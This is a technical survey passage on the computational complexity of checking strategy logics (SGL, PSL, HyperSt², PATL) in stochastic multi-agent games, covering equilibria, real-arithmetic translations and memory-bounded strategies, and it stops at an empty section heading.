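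In SGL's formula for an equilibrium with given payoffs, ‖1‖P≤c1(◇t1) has type Π₁. Joining the four conditions with "and" gives Δ₂, because SGL expresses "and" through a threshold formula. The outer quantifier then gives Σ₂. The NP result shows that this type is higher than necessary. A type is an upper bound on the complexity of checking a formula, and equivalent formulas can have different types. For example, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩⟨⟨2⟩⟩P≥0.5(◇t1) has type Σ₂, but the equivalent formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩P≥0.5(◇t1) has type Σ₁.

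A program can check formulas of any depth by running one loop for each strategy quantifier and storing only each loop's current strategy. With three quantifiers that each cover all 20 states of the earlier game, it stores 60 actions but may have to try 3⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10²⁸ combinations. Memory therefore grows only polynomially, so SGL model checking over memoryless deterministic strategies is in PSPACE.

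### Why alternation is hard

The matching lower bound uses quantified Boolean formulas, such as ∀x1 ∃x2 (x1 ↔ x2). Deciding whether such a formula is true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. The link to games is easy to see in a small construction, derived here from SGL's semantics. From the start, chance moves play to p1 or p2 with probability 1/2 each. At p1, agent 1 moves either to a state labelled x1 or to one without a label, and agent 2 has the same kind of choice at p2. Consider

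‖1‖⟨⟨2⟩⟩ ( P>0(◇x1) ↔ P>0(◇x2) ).

Once both strategies are fixed, P>0(◇x1) is true exactly when agent 1 chose the labelled state, so each agent's choice sets one variable. The formula is true because agent 2 can copy agent 1's choice. Swapping the quantifiers makes it false, because agent 2 must then choose first. With one agent for each variable, the same construction translates any quantified Boolean formula, so SGL model checking is PSPACE-hard and therefore PSPACE-complete.

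In this construction, the SGL formula grows with the Boolean formula. Baier and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for each k, one fixed SGL formula of type Σₖ is already Σₖ-hard to check, so only the game has to change. They build the Boolean formula into the game. At each "and", chance picks one of the parts and the SGL formula requires success with probability 1, while at each "or", success with positive probability is enough.

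Each group of literals gets its own part of the game, with its own copies of the variables. An agent could therefore be inconsistent, making a variable true in one place and false in another. The SGL formula prevents this by ensuring that no agent can gain from it. The formula is true if an agent that sets universally quantified variables is inconsistent, and false if only agents that set existentially quantified variables are inconsistent.

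Checking a fixed formula is unlikely to be PSPACE-hard. Every fixed formula has some type Σₖ, Πₖ or Δₖ, so PSPACE-hardness would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to that level. This helps designers, who usually check a short formula with two or three alternations on a large game.

The levels accumulate because strategies in SGL persist, so the truth of an inner formula depends on the outer strategies. In PATL, every ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ chooses strategies afresh, so an algorithm can work from the inside out, with only one guess at a time. Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems with Forgetful Strategies*, report that PATL model checking is Δ₂-complete when coalitions use memoryless deterministic strategies and may be unable to tell some states apart. They prove that allowing arbitrary LTL goals makes the problem PSPACE-complete. They also point out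 that guessing a strategy no longer works if coalitions may randomise, since there are then infinitely many strategies.

### Brute force for HyperSt²

For HyperSt², Gerlach and colleagues give a simple algorithm that works through a formula from the outside in:

1. For a state quantifier, it tries every state.
2. For a strategy quantifier, it tries every memoryless deterministic strategy of the named agents and attaches it to the named plays.
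3. For a probability term, it builds the product of the Markov chains of all plays and solves a system of linear equations.
4. For a comparison, it computes both sides and returns true or false.

The equilibrium formula of the running example has two state variables, v and w. With six states there are 36 pairs of starting states, and the formula is trivially true for the 35 in which the plays do not both start at s0. For the remaining pair, the algorithm goes through the profiles. It compares the payoff in play v with the payoff in play w, first for risk and pass by agent 1, then for help and grab by agent 2, and it stops at the first failure.

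| Profile | Comparisons for agent 1 | Comparisons for agent 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (risk, help) | 0.5 ≥ 0.5, 0.5 ≥ 0.8 | none needed | false |
| (risk, grab) | 0.5 ≥ 0.5, 0.5 ≥ 0 | 0 ≥ 0, 0 ≥ 0 | true |
| (pass, help) | 0.8 ≥ 0.5, 0.8 ≥ 0.8 | 0.8 ≥ 0.8, 0.8 ≥ 0.9 | false |
| (pass, grab) | 0 ≥ 0.5 | none needed | false |

The algorithm returns "true" after the second row, having made six comparisons. If the designer also required agent 2 to succeed with positive probability, the algorithm would have to check all four profiles before returning "false".

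Gerlach and colleagues bound the running time for a formula φ with n state quantifiers by a constant times

|φ| · |S|^(n|φ|) · |Act|^((|S|+n)|φ|) · |S|ⁿ.

The exponents are polynomial in the size of the input, so the problem is in EXPTIME. The bound predicts running time poorly for small cases. With |S| = 6, n = 2 and |φ| = 10, the factor |S|^(n|φ|) alone is about 3.7 × 10¹⁵.

### The price of several plays

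The product in step 3 records the current state of every play, so n plays require up to |S|ⁿ combinations of states and as many equations. With 20 states, two plays give up to 400 equations, and the six plays used to translate rPATL's equilibrium operator give up to 64 million. Gerlach and colleagues use the estimate that solving the equations takes time proportional to |S|³ⁿ.

If the number of state quantifiers is fixed, |S|ⁿ is polynomial in the size of the game. In that case, Gerlach and colleagues adapt SGL's types to HyperSt² and prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete. One state quantifier is enough for PSPACE-hardness, because the translation from quantified Boolean formulas also works in HyperSt².

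With an unlimited number of state quantifiers, the problem is PSPACE-hard even in Markov chains, where no player has a choice. For example, in a chain with two states, only one of which has the label "true", the formula ∀v ∃w (true_v ↔ true_w) expresses ∀x1 ∃x2 (x1 ↔ x2), with the states representing truth values.

For equilibria, a model checker can avoid the product because each probability term in the equilibrium formula involves only one play. In the running example, each term then needs at most 6 equations instead of 36. The tool Gerlach and colleagues built for their 2026 work on Markov decision processes also avoids the product, and it is orders of magnitude faster than more general solvers on the benchmarks that both can handle.

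Computing each probability separately still leaves the search for strategies, which can be hard even for one agent. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* builds on *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability (Extended Version)* (2025), which proves that comparing reachability probabilities over memoryless deterministic strategies is strongly NP-complete. "Strongly" means that the problem stays NP-hard even if the probabilities in the model involve only small numbers. The problem is in NP because, again, one can guess a strategy and check it. The hardness proof is a reduction from the problem of finding a path that visits every node of a graph exactly once, and it holds even for simple questions about whether two probabilities can be equal.

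Such equality questions can be easier if the agent may randomise. Suppose play starts at s1 in the running example, and a designer asks whether agent 2 can make success for both agents exactly as likely as success for agent 2 alone. These probabilities are 0.8 and 0 if agent 2 helps, and 0 and 0.9 if it grabs, so no deterministic strategy works. If agent 2 helps with probability 9/17 ≈ 0.53 and grabs otherwise, both are about 0.42. In general, if one strategy makes the first probability too high and another makes it too low, a suitable mixture makes the two probabilities equal. An algorithm restricted to deterministic strategies may have to search exponentially many combinations for an exact match.

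### The gap between PSPACE and EXPTIME

For HyperSt² formulas with any number of state quantifiers, Gerlach and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard and in EXPTIME. They leave open whether it is in PSPACE or is EXPTIME-hard, and no later paper seems to have settled this. They attribute the difficulty to the number of combinations of starting states, which is exponential in n.

However, a program can go through these combinations one at a time, which takes time but little memory. The same is true of the strategies, since it needs to store at most one action per state for each play. The system of |S|ⁿ equations, though, takes too much memory to write down.

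A standard technique from complexity theory appears to remove this obstacle, although the paper does not use it. Known algorithms can solve N linear equations in roughly (log N)² working memory if they can look up any coefficient on demand and output the solution digit by digit. For N = |S|ⁿ this is about (n log |S|)², which is polynomial. The program can recompute each coefficient when needed, since it is a product of n transition probabilities. The program can call itself to check whether an inner formula is true for a combination of states, and the depth of these calls is at most the length of the formula. Polynomial memory is also enough to identify the combinations from which the goal is out of reach and to compare sums and products of the resulting probabilities.

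If this argument is right, the problem is PSPACE-complete for any number of plays, and it is not EXPTIME-hard unless PSPACE = EXPTIME. The running time would still be exponential in the worst case, and recomputing coefficients would make the program slower than one that stores them.

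## Checking over randomised and bounded-memory strategies with real arithmetic

A program can list all memoryless deterministic strategies, but not the randomised ones, since even the running example has a profile for every pair of probabilities. The program can instead treat the probabilities as unknown numbers and turn the question into a sentence of real arithmetic, which is first-order logic over the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order. For example, the sentence ∃x (x · x = 2) is true, and ∃x (x · x = −1) is false. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides whether any such sentence is true. No such algorithm exists for the natural numbers, because there the same logic can describe computations.

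### From strategies to real variables

SGL, PSL and HyperSt² use versions of the same translation. It works as follows for memoryless strategies in a turn-based game with a reachability goal.

1. For each quantified strategy x, state s and action a, introduce a real variable r(x, s, a), the probability that x picks a in s. The quantifier ∃x becomes ∃ over all these variables, and ∀x becomes ∀.
2. Require these variables to form distributions: r(x, s, a) ≥ 0 for every action, and Σ_a r(x, s, a) = 1 in every state.
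3. For each probability term, introduce a variable z_s for each state s, the probability of reaching the goal from s. Set z_s = 1 in goal states. In every other state, require z_s = Σ_a r(x, s, a) · Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · z_s′, where x is the strategy of the agent that owns s.
4. Add a condition that selects the least solution of these equations.
5. Replace each probability in the original formula by the value of z_s at the starting state, and keep the comparisons and the logical connectives as they are.

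In a concurrent game, the product of all the agents' action probabilities replaces r(x, s, a). For other LTL goals, one first combines the game with an automaton, as in the deterministic case.

With deterministic strategies, every r(x, s, a) is 0 or 1, so the equations in step 3 are linear once the program has chosen a strategy. When strategies are randomised, the equations multiply unknown action probabilities by unknown values of z, so linear programming no longer solves them.

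### Why the equations need an extra condition

Suppose that an agent at a state w can either wait, which leads back to w, or go, which reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise leads to a dead end. Let y be the probability of going and z the probability of reaching the goal from w. The dead end contributes 0, so step 3 gives

z = (1 − y)z + 0.5y.

If y > 0, the only solution is z = 0.5. If y = 0, the equation becomes z = z and every number solves it, although an agent that waits forever never reaches the goal. Without step 4, the program would therefore accept the claim that the agent can reach the goal with probability at least 0.9, using y = 0 and z = 0.9. The program can't remove the loop beforehand, because the value of y isn't fixed yet.

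Gerlach and colleagues solve this by adding a real variable d_s for each state that acts as a distance to the goal. If z_s > 0, the strategies must lead from s, with positive probability, either to a goal state or to a state s′ with d_s′ < d_s. If the agent only waits, the sole successor of w is w itself. Since d_w < d_w is impossible, z_w must be 0.

The condition also rules out longer loops. Suppose some states that cannot reach the goal had positive values, and let S be the set of those with the highest value. Each value is an average over the successors, so all successors of states in S would also be in S. But a state in S with the smallest distance would need a successor with a smaller distance, which is impossible because that successor would be in S too.

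Baier and colleagues avoid the extra condition in SGL, which only compares probabilities with constants. If some solution of the equations is at most 0.3, the least one is too, so "at most 0.3" needs no further test. They rewrite "at least 0.7" as "the probability of failure is at most 0.3" and use the equations for failure. This method doesn't work for PSL and HyperSt², which compare and add unknown probabilities and so need their exact values.

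### All equilibria of the running example

As before, let p be the probability that agent 1 takes the risk and q the probability that agent 2 would help. For the goal ◇t1, the equations are

z_s1 = 0.8q and z_s0 = 0.5p + (1 − p)z_s1,

which give u1(p, q) = 0.5p + 0.8(1 − p)q. The equations for ◇t2 give u2(p, q) = (1 − p)(0.9 − 0.1q). With all variables ranging from 0 to 1, the equilibrium formula becomes

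∃p ∃q ( ∀p′ u1(p′, q) ≤ u1(p, q) ∧ ∀q′ u2(p, q′) ≤ u2(p, q) ).

Moving everything to the left side turns the two best-response conditions into

(p′ − p)(0.5 − 0.8q) ≤ 0 for every p′,

0.1(1 − p)(q − q′) ≤ 0 for every q′.

Both left sides are linear in the deviation, so the conditions hold for all deviations if they hold for the two pure ones. Setting p′ to 0 and 1, and q′ to 0, leaves three conditions without quantifiers:

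- p(0.5 − 0.8q) ≥ 0;
- (1 − p)(0.5 − 0.8q) ≤ 0;
- (1 − p)q ≤ 0.

The case q′ = 1 adds nothing, because agent 2 never gains by helping more. By the third condition, p = 1 or q = 0. If q = 0, the second condition becomes 0.5(1 − p) ≤ 0, so p = 1 in either case. The first condition then requires 0.5 − 0.8q ≥ 0. The equilibria are therefore exactly the profiles with

p = 1 and q ≤ 5/8.

Agent 1 never passes in any of these equilibria. To deter agent 1 from passing, agent 2 only has to plan to grab with probability at least 3/8, and planning to help doesn't lower its payoff because play never reaches s1. Every equilibrium gives agent 1 a payoff of 0.5 and agent 2 a payoff of 0, so even with randomisation, agent 2 has no chance of succeeding in equilibrium.

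Only the equilibrium with q = 0 is subgame-perfect, because agent 2 earns 0.9 − 0.1q from s1 and any chance of helping lowers this payoff.

If the partner holds shares, agent 2's condition becomes (1 − p)(1 − q) ≤ 0, and agent 1's conditions stay the same. The solutions are (pass, help), where p = 0 and q = 1, and, as before, all profiles with p = 1 and q ≤ 5/8.

Real arithmetic has general methods for removing quantifiers in this way, including for polynomials of higher degree, where testing the endpoints is not enough. One of them, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, splits the space of possible values into finitely many cells so that no polynomial in the formula changes sign within a cell. Each comparison is then either true throughout a cell or false throughout it, so the program needs to test only one point per cell.

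### Adding modes and plays

For strategies with at most k modes, Gerlach and colleagues extend the translation by making the action probabilities depend on the mode q, so r(x, s, a) becomes r(x, s, q, a). They also add variables m(x, s, q, q′), which equal 1 if the automaton moves from mode q to mode q′ on observing s, and 0 otherwise. For each s and q, exactly one of these variables is 1. The program thus searches for the automaton and the action probabilities at the same time.

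The states of the game become pairs from S × Q, where Q is the set of modes. A formula that compares n plays needs an unknown probability for every combination of n such pairs, so a probability term has (|S| · |Q|)ⁿ unknowns. If several agents have their own automata, Q must contain every combination of their modes, so two agents with k modes each give k² combinations. The table applies these counts to the running example, which has six states.

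| Modes per agent | One play | Two plays | Six plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 36 | 46,656 |
| 2 | 24 | 576 | 191,102,976 |
| 3 | 54 | 2,916 | about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |

Two plays are enough for HyperSt²'s equilibrium formula, but the translation of rPATL's equilibrium operator needs six. As with deterministic strategies, a model checker can avoid the product if each probability term mentions only one play. With two modes, the equilibrium formula would then need 24 unknowns per term instead of 576.

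Gerlach and colleagues' pseudocode needs some repair before anyone implements it. It copies the truth value of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ from φ under a single choice of strategy. If a negation precedes the quantifier, the program could therefore make "agent 1 has no strategy that succeeds" true by choosing a strategy that fails. A nested quantifier also selects one strategy for all states, although the semantics allow a different choice in each state. Both errors disappear if the translation defines the truth value separately for each state and requires that it be "false" only if every strategy fails. The checking problem remains decidable after this change.

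### Upper and lower bounds

The algorithm of Ben-Or, Kozen and Reif decides real arithmetic in exponential space. The space it uses is exponential in the number of quantifiers but only logarithmic in the length of the formula. A translation can therefore produce long formulas, but it must use few variables to keep the space small. The table gives the resulting bounds, all for randomised strategies.

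| Logic | Strategies | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualitative SGL | memoryless | PSPACE | PSPACE-hard |
| SGL | memoryless | EXPSPACE or 2EXPSPACE | PSPACE-hard |
| PSL | memoryless | exponential space in the game, triply exponential in the formula | as hard as real arithmetic |
| Vanilla PSL, fixed nesting depth | memoryless | EXPSPACE | as hard as real arithmetic |
| HyperSt² | k modes | decidable | PSPACE-hard |

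Baier and colleagues place SGL in EXPSPACE, while *Probabilistic Strategy Logic* derives only 2EXPSPACE (doubly exponential space) from the same algorithm. The difference seems to come from nested threshold formulas. Evaluating an outer threshold formula requires finding the states where the inner formula is true, and Baier and colleagues write out the inner formula's translation once for every state. With 20 states and four levels of nesting, the innermost formula appears at least 20³ = 8,000 times, each time with its own variables.

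The number of variables thus grows exponentially with the nesting depth, and the space required grows doubly exponentially. For any fixed depth, the number of variables is polynomial and the EXPSPACE bound holds.

A standard technique appears to give EXPSPACE for every depth, although neither paper uses it. One can write the inner formula once, for a universally quantified state encoded as a list with a single one and zeros elsewhere, and require the recorded truth value to be correct for every such list. One can avoid separate copies for "true" and "false" in a similar way. Each level of nesting then adds only polynomially many variables. The same change should remove the nesting depth from the bound for vanilla PSL, which is otherwise doubly exponential in that depth.

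Full PSL has a higher complexity bound because of its LTL goals. A deterministic automaton for an LTL goal can have doubly exponentially many states, each of which needs its own variables, and the decision procedure adds another exponential. If designers wrote the automata themselves, as in SGL, the bound would fall to 2EXPSPACE. Vanilla formulas avoid the blow-up in states because an automaton for a single temporal operator has constant size. According to *Probabilistic Strategy Logic*, allowing goals of the form □◇φ, "φ holds infinitely often", does not raise the complexity.

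Checking qualitative SGL, where all thresholds are 0 or 1, doesn't require real arithmetic. In a finite game, whether a memoryless profile reaches a goal with positive probability or with probability 1 depends only on which actions have positive probability. Baier and colleagues therefore guess a set of actions for each state instead of a distribution. In the running example, each agent can use only its first action, only its second, or both, which leaves nine cases to check. The complexity is the same as for deterministic strategies, including the levels of the polynomial hierarchy for formulas with a fixed number of alternations.

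For general SGL, the complexity also depends on the number of alternations. Baier and colleagues report that exponential time is enough if this number is fixed, and that polynomial space is enough if the formula has type Σ₁, such as a single existential strategy quantifier in front of a threshold formula.

For HyperSt², Gerlach and colleagues prove only that the problem is decidable for each k. They refer to a procedure for real arithmetic that takes time doubly exponential in the number of variables. If k, the number of plays and the number of agents are all fixed, the sharing described above keeps the number of variables in the repaired translation polynomial, so the problem should be in EXPSPACE.

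### Real arithmetic inside a one-agent game

*Probabilistic Strategy Logic* also shows how to translate in the other direction, from any sentence of real arithmetic to a vanilla PSL formula about a game with one agent and no chance.

The difficulty is that a strategy consists of probabilities between 0 and 1, while a variable of real arithmetic can have any value. The solution is to represent each number r by two probabilities a and b with

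r = 1/a − 1/b.

For example, a = 1/3 and b = 1/6 represent −3, since 3 − 6 = −3. Every real number has such a representation with a and b both below 1/2, so a and b can always be probabilities in a single distribution.

The game has a start state and, for each variable x of the sentence, two further states labelled x1 and x2. From the start state, the agent can move to any of these states or stay where it is. The quantifier ∃x becomes a quantifier over strategies. If a strategy moves to x1 with probability a and to x2 with probability b, the term

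P(X x1)⁻¹ − P(X x2)⁻¹

has the value r. The formula then uses this term wherever the sentence uses x. It must also exclude strategies that give either move probability 0, because the term would be undefined. The sentence ∃x (x · x = 2), for instance, becomes the claim that the agent has a strategy for which the square of this term is 2.

The resulting formula has no nested probability terms, and its length grows linearly with that of the sentence. A faster algorithm for this small part of PSL would therefore also give a faster algorithm for real arithmetic. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that deciding real arithmetic takes at least exponential time. The game is trivial, so the hardness comes from the formula's arithmetic and alternating quantifiers. A designer who writes short formulas with few alternations may avoid most of this hardness.

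### Equilibria with payoff bounds

The constrained existence problem is one of these easier cases. The condition "for all deviations" normally adds a universal quantifier, but the linear program from the deterministic case again replaces it. In states owned by the other agents, the program now uses their unknown action probabilities instead of a prescribed action. Any non-negative solution to its constraints is an upper bound on what an agent can obtain by deviating, so the program no longer has to find the smallest values. If this bound is no higher than the agent's payoff at the starting state, the agent cannot gain. The problem thus becomes a formula with only existential quantifiers.

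In the running example, the lowest possible bound for agent 2 is 0.9 at s1 and therefore 0.9(1 − p) at s0. Agent 2's payoff reaches this bound only if p = 1 or q = 0, as derived above.

An algorithm by John Canny decides existential formulas of real arithmetic in polynomial space, so Ummels and Wojtczak report that the constrained existence problem for memoryless randomised equilibria is in PSPACE for most kinds of goal. The problem is also NP-hard. A randomised profile may contain irrational probabilities, so unlike a deterministic profile, it cannot always serve as a short certificate.

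Ummels and Wojtczak show that this is a serious obstacle by a reduction from the square-root-sum problem, which is to decide, given whole numbers d1, …, dn and k, whether √d1 + … + √dn is at least k. Such sums can be extremely close to each other. For example, √10 + √11 and √5 + √18 differ by only about 0.0002. In 2011, nobody had found a polynomial limit on the number of digits needed to compare them, and Ummels and Wojtczak called it a long-standing open problem whether the square-root-sum problem is in the polynomial hierarchy. A proof that the equilibrium problem is in NP would settle that question.

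The class ∃ℝ, which lies between NP and PSPACE, contains the problems that can be translated in polynomial time into existential sentences of real arithmetic. Hansen and Sølvsten (2020), in *∃R-Completeness of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, prove that the constrained existence problem is complete for ∃ℝ in turn-based games with rewards at end states. It stays complete even for games without chance or cycles. Backward induction quickly finds *some* equilibrium in these games, so the difficulty comes from the payoff bounds.

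### Agents that cannot see everything

To model an agent that cannot distinguish two states s and s′, one adds the equation r(x, s, a) = r(x, s′, a) for every action a. According to *Probabilistic Strategy Logic*, the same algorithm then works, and it can also restrict a variable to deterministic strategies by requiring each state to have an action with probability 1.

The extra equations leave the general bounds for PSL unchanged, but they make best responses harder to compute. Suppose a walker passes two junctions that look alike and has to turn left at the first and right at the second. A memoryless walker that turns left with probability r succeeds with probability r(1 − r). The two deterministic memoryless strategies, r = 0 and r = 1, always fail, and the best choice, r = 1/2, succeeds with probability 1/4. A deterministic walker with two memory modes can always succeed.

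The payoff r(1 − r) is not linear in r, so checking only pure deviations is no longer enough to test a best response, and the linear program no longer replaces the universal quantifier. If the walker instead had to turn left at both junctions with probability exactly 1/2, it would need r = 1/√2, which is irrational.

Even without chance, no algorithm can decide what coalitions can enforce if their members see only part of the state but remember everything they have seen. Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026) recall this result in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* and therefore study PATL for coalitions whose strategies have at most b modes. The other agents may still use unlimited memory.

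They describe memory with an automaton, whereas some earlier work uses the last b observations. The difference matters if, for example, an agent sees either blue or red, waits in a neutral state for an unpredictable time, and then has to choose the matching colour. An automaton with two modes stores the colour for as long as necessary, but an agent that remembers only the last b observations forgets it if the wait is too long, however large b is.

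Berthon and colleagues also allow for errors in the transition probabilities. For example, suppose two companies on a river can each treat their wastewater or discharge it. If the water quality is normal and only one company treats its wastewater, the quality becomes high with probability 0.5 and low otherwise. A single company can therefore ensure high quality at the next step with probability at least 0.5. If the true probabilities may differ from the model's by up to 0.05, the company can no longer guarantee this, since the actual probability could be 0.45. The two companies together can still ensure high quality with probability at least 0.95.

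Checking a PATL formula is in Σ₂ if the coalition's strategies are deterministic and each transition probability can be wrong by up to ε. The algorithm guesses the coalition's automaton and treats the other agents and the errors as a single adversary. The problem is also in Σ₂ if the probabilities depend on a fixed number of unknown parameters. If there can be any number of parameters and strategies are randomised, Berthon and colleagues place the problem in a class that corresponds to real arithmetic with three alternating blocks of quantifiers, starting with ∃.

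When several transitions depend on the same parameter, the order of quantifiers again matters. Suppose that one action succeeds with probability 0.5 + x and another with probability 0.5 − x, where x is unknown and lies between −0.05 and 0.05. For each x, at least one of the actions succeeds with probability at least 0.5, but neither action does so for every x. Berthon and colleagues' formal definition requires only that the formula be true for each x separately, so it allows a different strategy for each value, but a designer who doesn't know x needs one strategy that works for every value.

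PATL cannot express that a strategy profile is an equilibrium, so these results concern only what a coalition can enforce. The translation into real arithmetic would allow similar memory bounds in PSL's equilibrium formula, but checking it would require more computation.

### Bounding the description instead of the memory

A natural strategy is a list of rules, and the bound limits the total length of their conditions. A program can list all combinations of conditions up to a given length. If the rules may randomise, the only remaining real variables are the probabilities they assign to actions.

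*Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) studies model checking for PATL with natural strategies. If the coalition's strategies are deterministic, the problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because one can guess a short list of rules and check it. If the strategies can be randomised, the paper uses real arithmetic to give an EXPSPACE bound.

Berthon and colleagues note that natural strategies, which are lists of rules, can become exponentially longer when represented as automata, so their algorithm would be a poor way to search for them. When the agents are people, a limit on the length of the rules may also be more realistic than a limit on the number of modes.

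### Solvers in practice

The papers that introduced SGL, PSL and HyperSt² don't report any implementation of their translations. A designer could write out the formula for a small game and run a general-purpose solver for real arithmetic, but the number of variables soon becomes a problem. For the two-play equilibrium formula of the running example, Gerlach and colleagues' encoding has four probability terms, each with 36 unknown probabilities and 36 distances. That makes 288 real variables before counting the strategies, whereas the calculation by hand needed only p, q, p′ and q′. If a method's running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables, adding one variable can square the running time in the worst case.

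Existential formulas are the most promising, because SMT solvers can search directly for numbers that satisfy them. PRISM-games already uses them for matrix games, but it must find all equilibria of each game, which is slow. A designer who needs only one equilibrium within given payoff bounds can stop at the first solution, which may be much faster. Formulas with alternating quantifiers require quantifier elimination and are probably practical only for games with a few choices. PSL's formula for the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is one example.

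A program can use the linear conditions for best responses and compute each play separately. It can also guess which actions have positive probability before it calls the solver, which removes many variables and lets the program find most loops in advance.

Tools are less developed for strategies that must also withstand errors in the model. Berthon and colleagues mention promising experiments for single-agent models but consider it too early to implement the techniques for multi-agent systems.

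## How a limit on memory changes what the formula says

Restricting agents to memoryless or k-memory strategies makes the formulas for optimality and equilibrium decidable, but it also changes their meaning. If all strategies must be memoryless, so must the alternatives y in PSL's best-response formula, and "no strategy does better" becomes "no memoryless strategy does better". An agent may then count as playing a best response even if it could do better by using memory.

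### One agent at a hub

Suppose a single agent starts at a hub. From there it can visit state a, which leads back to the hub, or go to state b, where it stays forever. Its goal is to visit a and then b, written ◇(a ∧ ◇b). Its score is the probability of achieving this.

A memoryless deterministic agent makes the same choice on every visit to the hub. It either keeps returning to a or goes straight to b, and scores 0 either way.

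A memoryless randomised agent goes to b with some probability p on each visit. If p > 0, it eventually reaches b with probability 1 and fails only if it goes there on the first visit, so it scores 1 − p. If p = 0, it never reaches b and scores 0. The score can be arbitrarily close to 1, but no p is optimal because a smaller positive p always scores higher.

An agent with two modes can remember whether it has visited a. It goes to a first and to b second, and scores 1.

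| Strategies allowed | Possible scores | Does an optimal strategy exist? |
|---|---|---|
| memoryless deterministic | 0 | yes, every strategy is optimal |
| memoryless randomised | from 0 up to, but not including, 1 | no |
| at most two modes | from 0 to 1 | yes |

The claim "an optimal strategy exists" is thus true, then false, then true again as the class of strategies grows. HyperSt² can express this claim even though its grammar does not allow one ◇ directly inside another. The agent succeeds exactly when it visits both states, so its score is P(◇a) + P(◇b) − P(◇(a ∨ b)). The optimality formula can compare this score between two plays.

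The first "true" could mislead a designer. Suppose the agent can start by taking a gamble that succeeds with probability 0.5 instead of entering the hub. Over memoryless deterministic strategies, the formula holds only for the gamble, even though an agent with one bit of memory could enter the hub and be certain to succeed.

Randomisation makes up for most of the missing memory here, but the agent takes longer to reach b. With p = 0.01, it scores 0.99 but visits a 99 times on average before going to b.

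### Answers that do not carry over

If a claim has only existential strategy quantifiers in front of a comparison, such as "some strategy scores at least 0.5", allowing a larger class of strategies can make a false claim true but never a true claim false. The reverse holds for a claim with only universal quantifiers. The optimality formula has one quantifier of each kind, so a larger class adds both candidates for the optimal strategy and rivals to compare them with. The formula can therefore change from true to false or from false to true.

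Baier and colleagues note that SGL has a different truth relation for each of four classes of strategies: memoryless deterministic, memoryless randomised, history-dependent deterministic and history-dependent randomised. Two formulas about the hub show this. The formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩P≥1(◇(a ∧ ◇b)) is true only if agent 1 may use memory, and ⟨⟨1⟩⟩P=0.5(X a) is true only if it may randomise.

"Memoryless equilibrium" also has two meanings. Ummels and Wojtczak test a memoryless profile against all deviations, including those that use memory, so a profile that passes is an ordinary Nash equilibrium whose strategies happen to be memoryless. The equilibrium formula of HyperSt², evaluated over memoryless strategies, only requires that no agent gain by switching to another memoryless strategy. At the hub, both deterministic strategies pass the HyperSt² test but fail Ummels and Wojtczak's.

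### When memoryless alternatives are enough

For many goals the two tests agree. If the other agents play memoryless strategies, deterministic or randomised, an agent considering a deviation faces a Markov decision process with the same finite set of states as the game. If its goal is reachability, some memoryless deterministic strategy does as well as any strategy with memory and randomisation. The chance of still reaching a target from a state does not depend on how play got there, so the agent has no reason to choose differently on a later visit.

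The same is true of safety and parity goals. A Rabin goal specifies several pairs of sets and requires that, for at least one pair, play visits the first set infinitely often and the second only finitely often. Ummels and Wojtczak report the stronger result that an agent with a Rabin goal needs neither memory nor randomisation, even against an opponent in a turn-based game with chance.

Under these conditions, a checker that tries only memoryless deterministic deviations gives the right answer about all deviations, so every profile it accepts is a real Nash equilibrium. This also holds for concurrent games, because fixing the other agents' memoryless strategies still leaves a Markov decision process.

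If the other agents have memory, the deviating agent may have to keep track of their modes. With two agents and a limit of k modes each, it can do this within its own limit by running a copy of the other agent's automaton, because modes change only in response to the states visited.

With three agents, a best response to agents with k modes each may need more than k modes. Suppose the agents see two random bits, and play then moves to a state where the bits are no longer visible. Agent 1 will repeat the first bit and agent 2 the second, and agent 3 must predict both beforehand. Agents 1 and 2 need two modes each to remember one bit, but agent 3 needs four to remember both. If each agent is limited to two modes, agent 3 succeeds with probability at most 1/2, and a strategy that achieves this satisfies the formula for a best response.

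The problem with the two bits arises when three separate quantifiers choose three automata. The single quantifier ⟨⟨1,2,3⟩⟩, as Gerlach and colleagues define it, avoids this problem because it chooses one automaton that all three agents share, and a deviating agent with the same number of modes can copy it.

### Goals that need memory

The hub shows that the argument fails for goals that depend on the order of events. A standard repair is to combine the game with an automaton that tracks the deviating agent's goal. In the combined game, the goal becomes, for example, a parity goal, and a memoryless deterministic strategy is again enough. If the other agents are memoryless, this strategy needs at most one mode per automaton state in the original game.

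A designer can also build the record into the game by splitting the hub into two states, one for "before a" and one for "after a". This makes memoryless checks valid for that agent. But the other agents can see the new states too, so they gain memory they were not supposed to have under the restriction.

Memoryless strategies can also be suboptimal when the goals have no explicit order. Suppose the agent at the hub receives 1 for ever reaching a and 1 for ever reaching b. Each part is a reachability goal, and the payoff P(◇a) + P(◇b) is an ordinary PSL term. A memoryless deterministic agent gets 1, a memoryless randomised one gets 2 − p for any p > 0, and an agent with two modes gets 2. A formula that adds up several goals for one agent therefore needs more care than one that gives each agent a single target.

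Deadlines have a similar effect. Suppose an agent has two steps to reach a target. A fast action succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in failure. A careful action succeeds with probability 0.4 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Taking the careful action first and the fast one second succeeds with probability 0.4 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.7. The best memoryless strategy takes the careful action both times and succeeds with probability 0.64. Backward induction in PRISM-games avoids this problem because it chooses an action separately for each number of steps left.

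If a goal concerns what happens infinitely often, randomisation can replace memory completely. The robot that has to keep visiting two rooms can toss a coin in the corridor each time instead of using a second mode. More generally, Ummels and Wojtczak state that if agents can keep play inside a connected set of states, choosing at random among the moves that stay inside visits every state of the set infinitely often with probability 1. Memoryless randomised strategies are therefore enough for a single agent with any Muller goal. The agent heads for a set of states that satisfies the goal and then moves through it at random.

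All of this assumes that agents observe the state. The walker who cannot tell two junctions apart gains from a second memory mode, even though its goal is plain reachability.

### Who is subject to the limit

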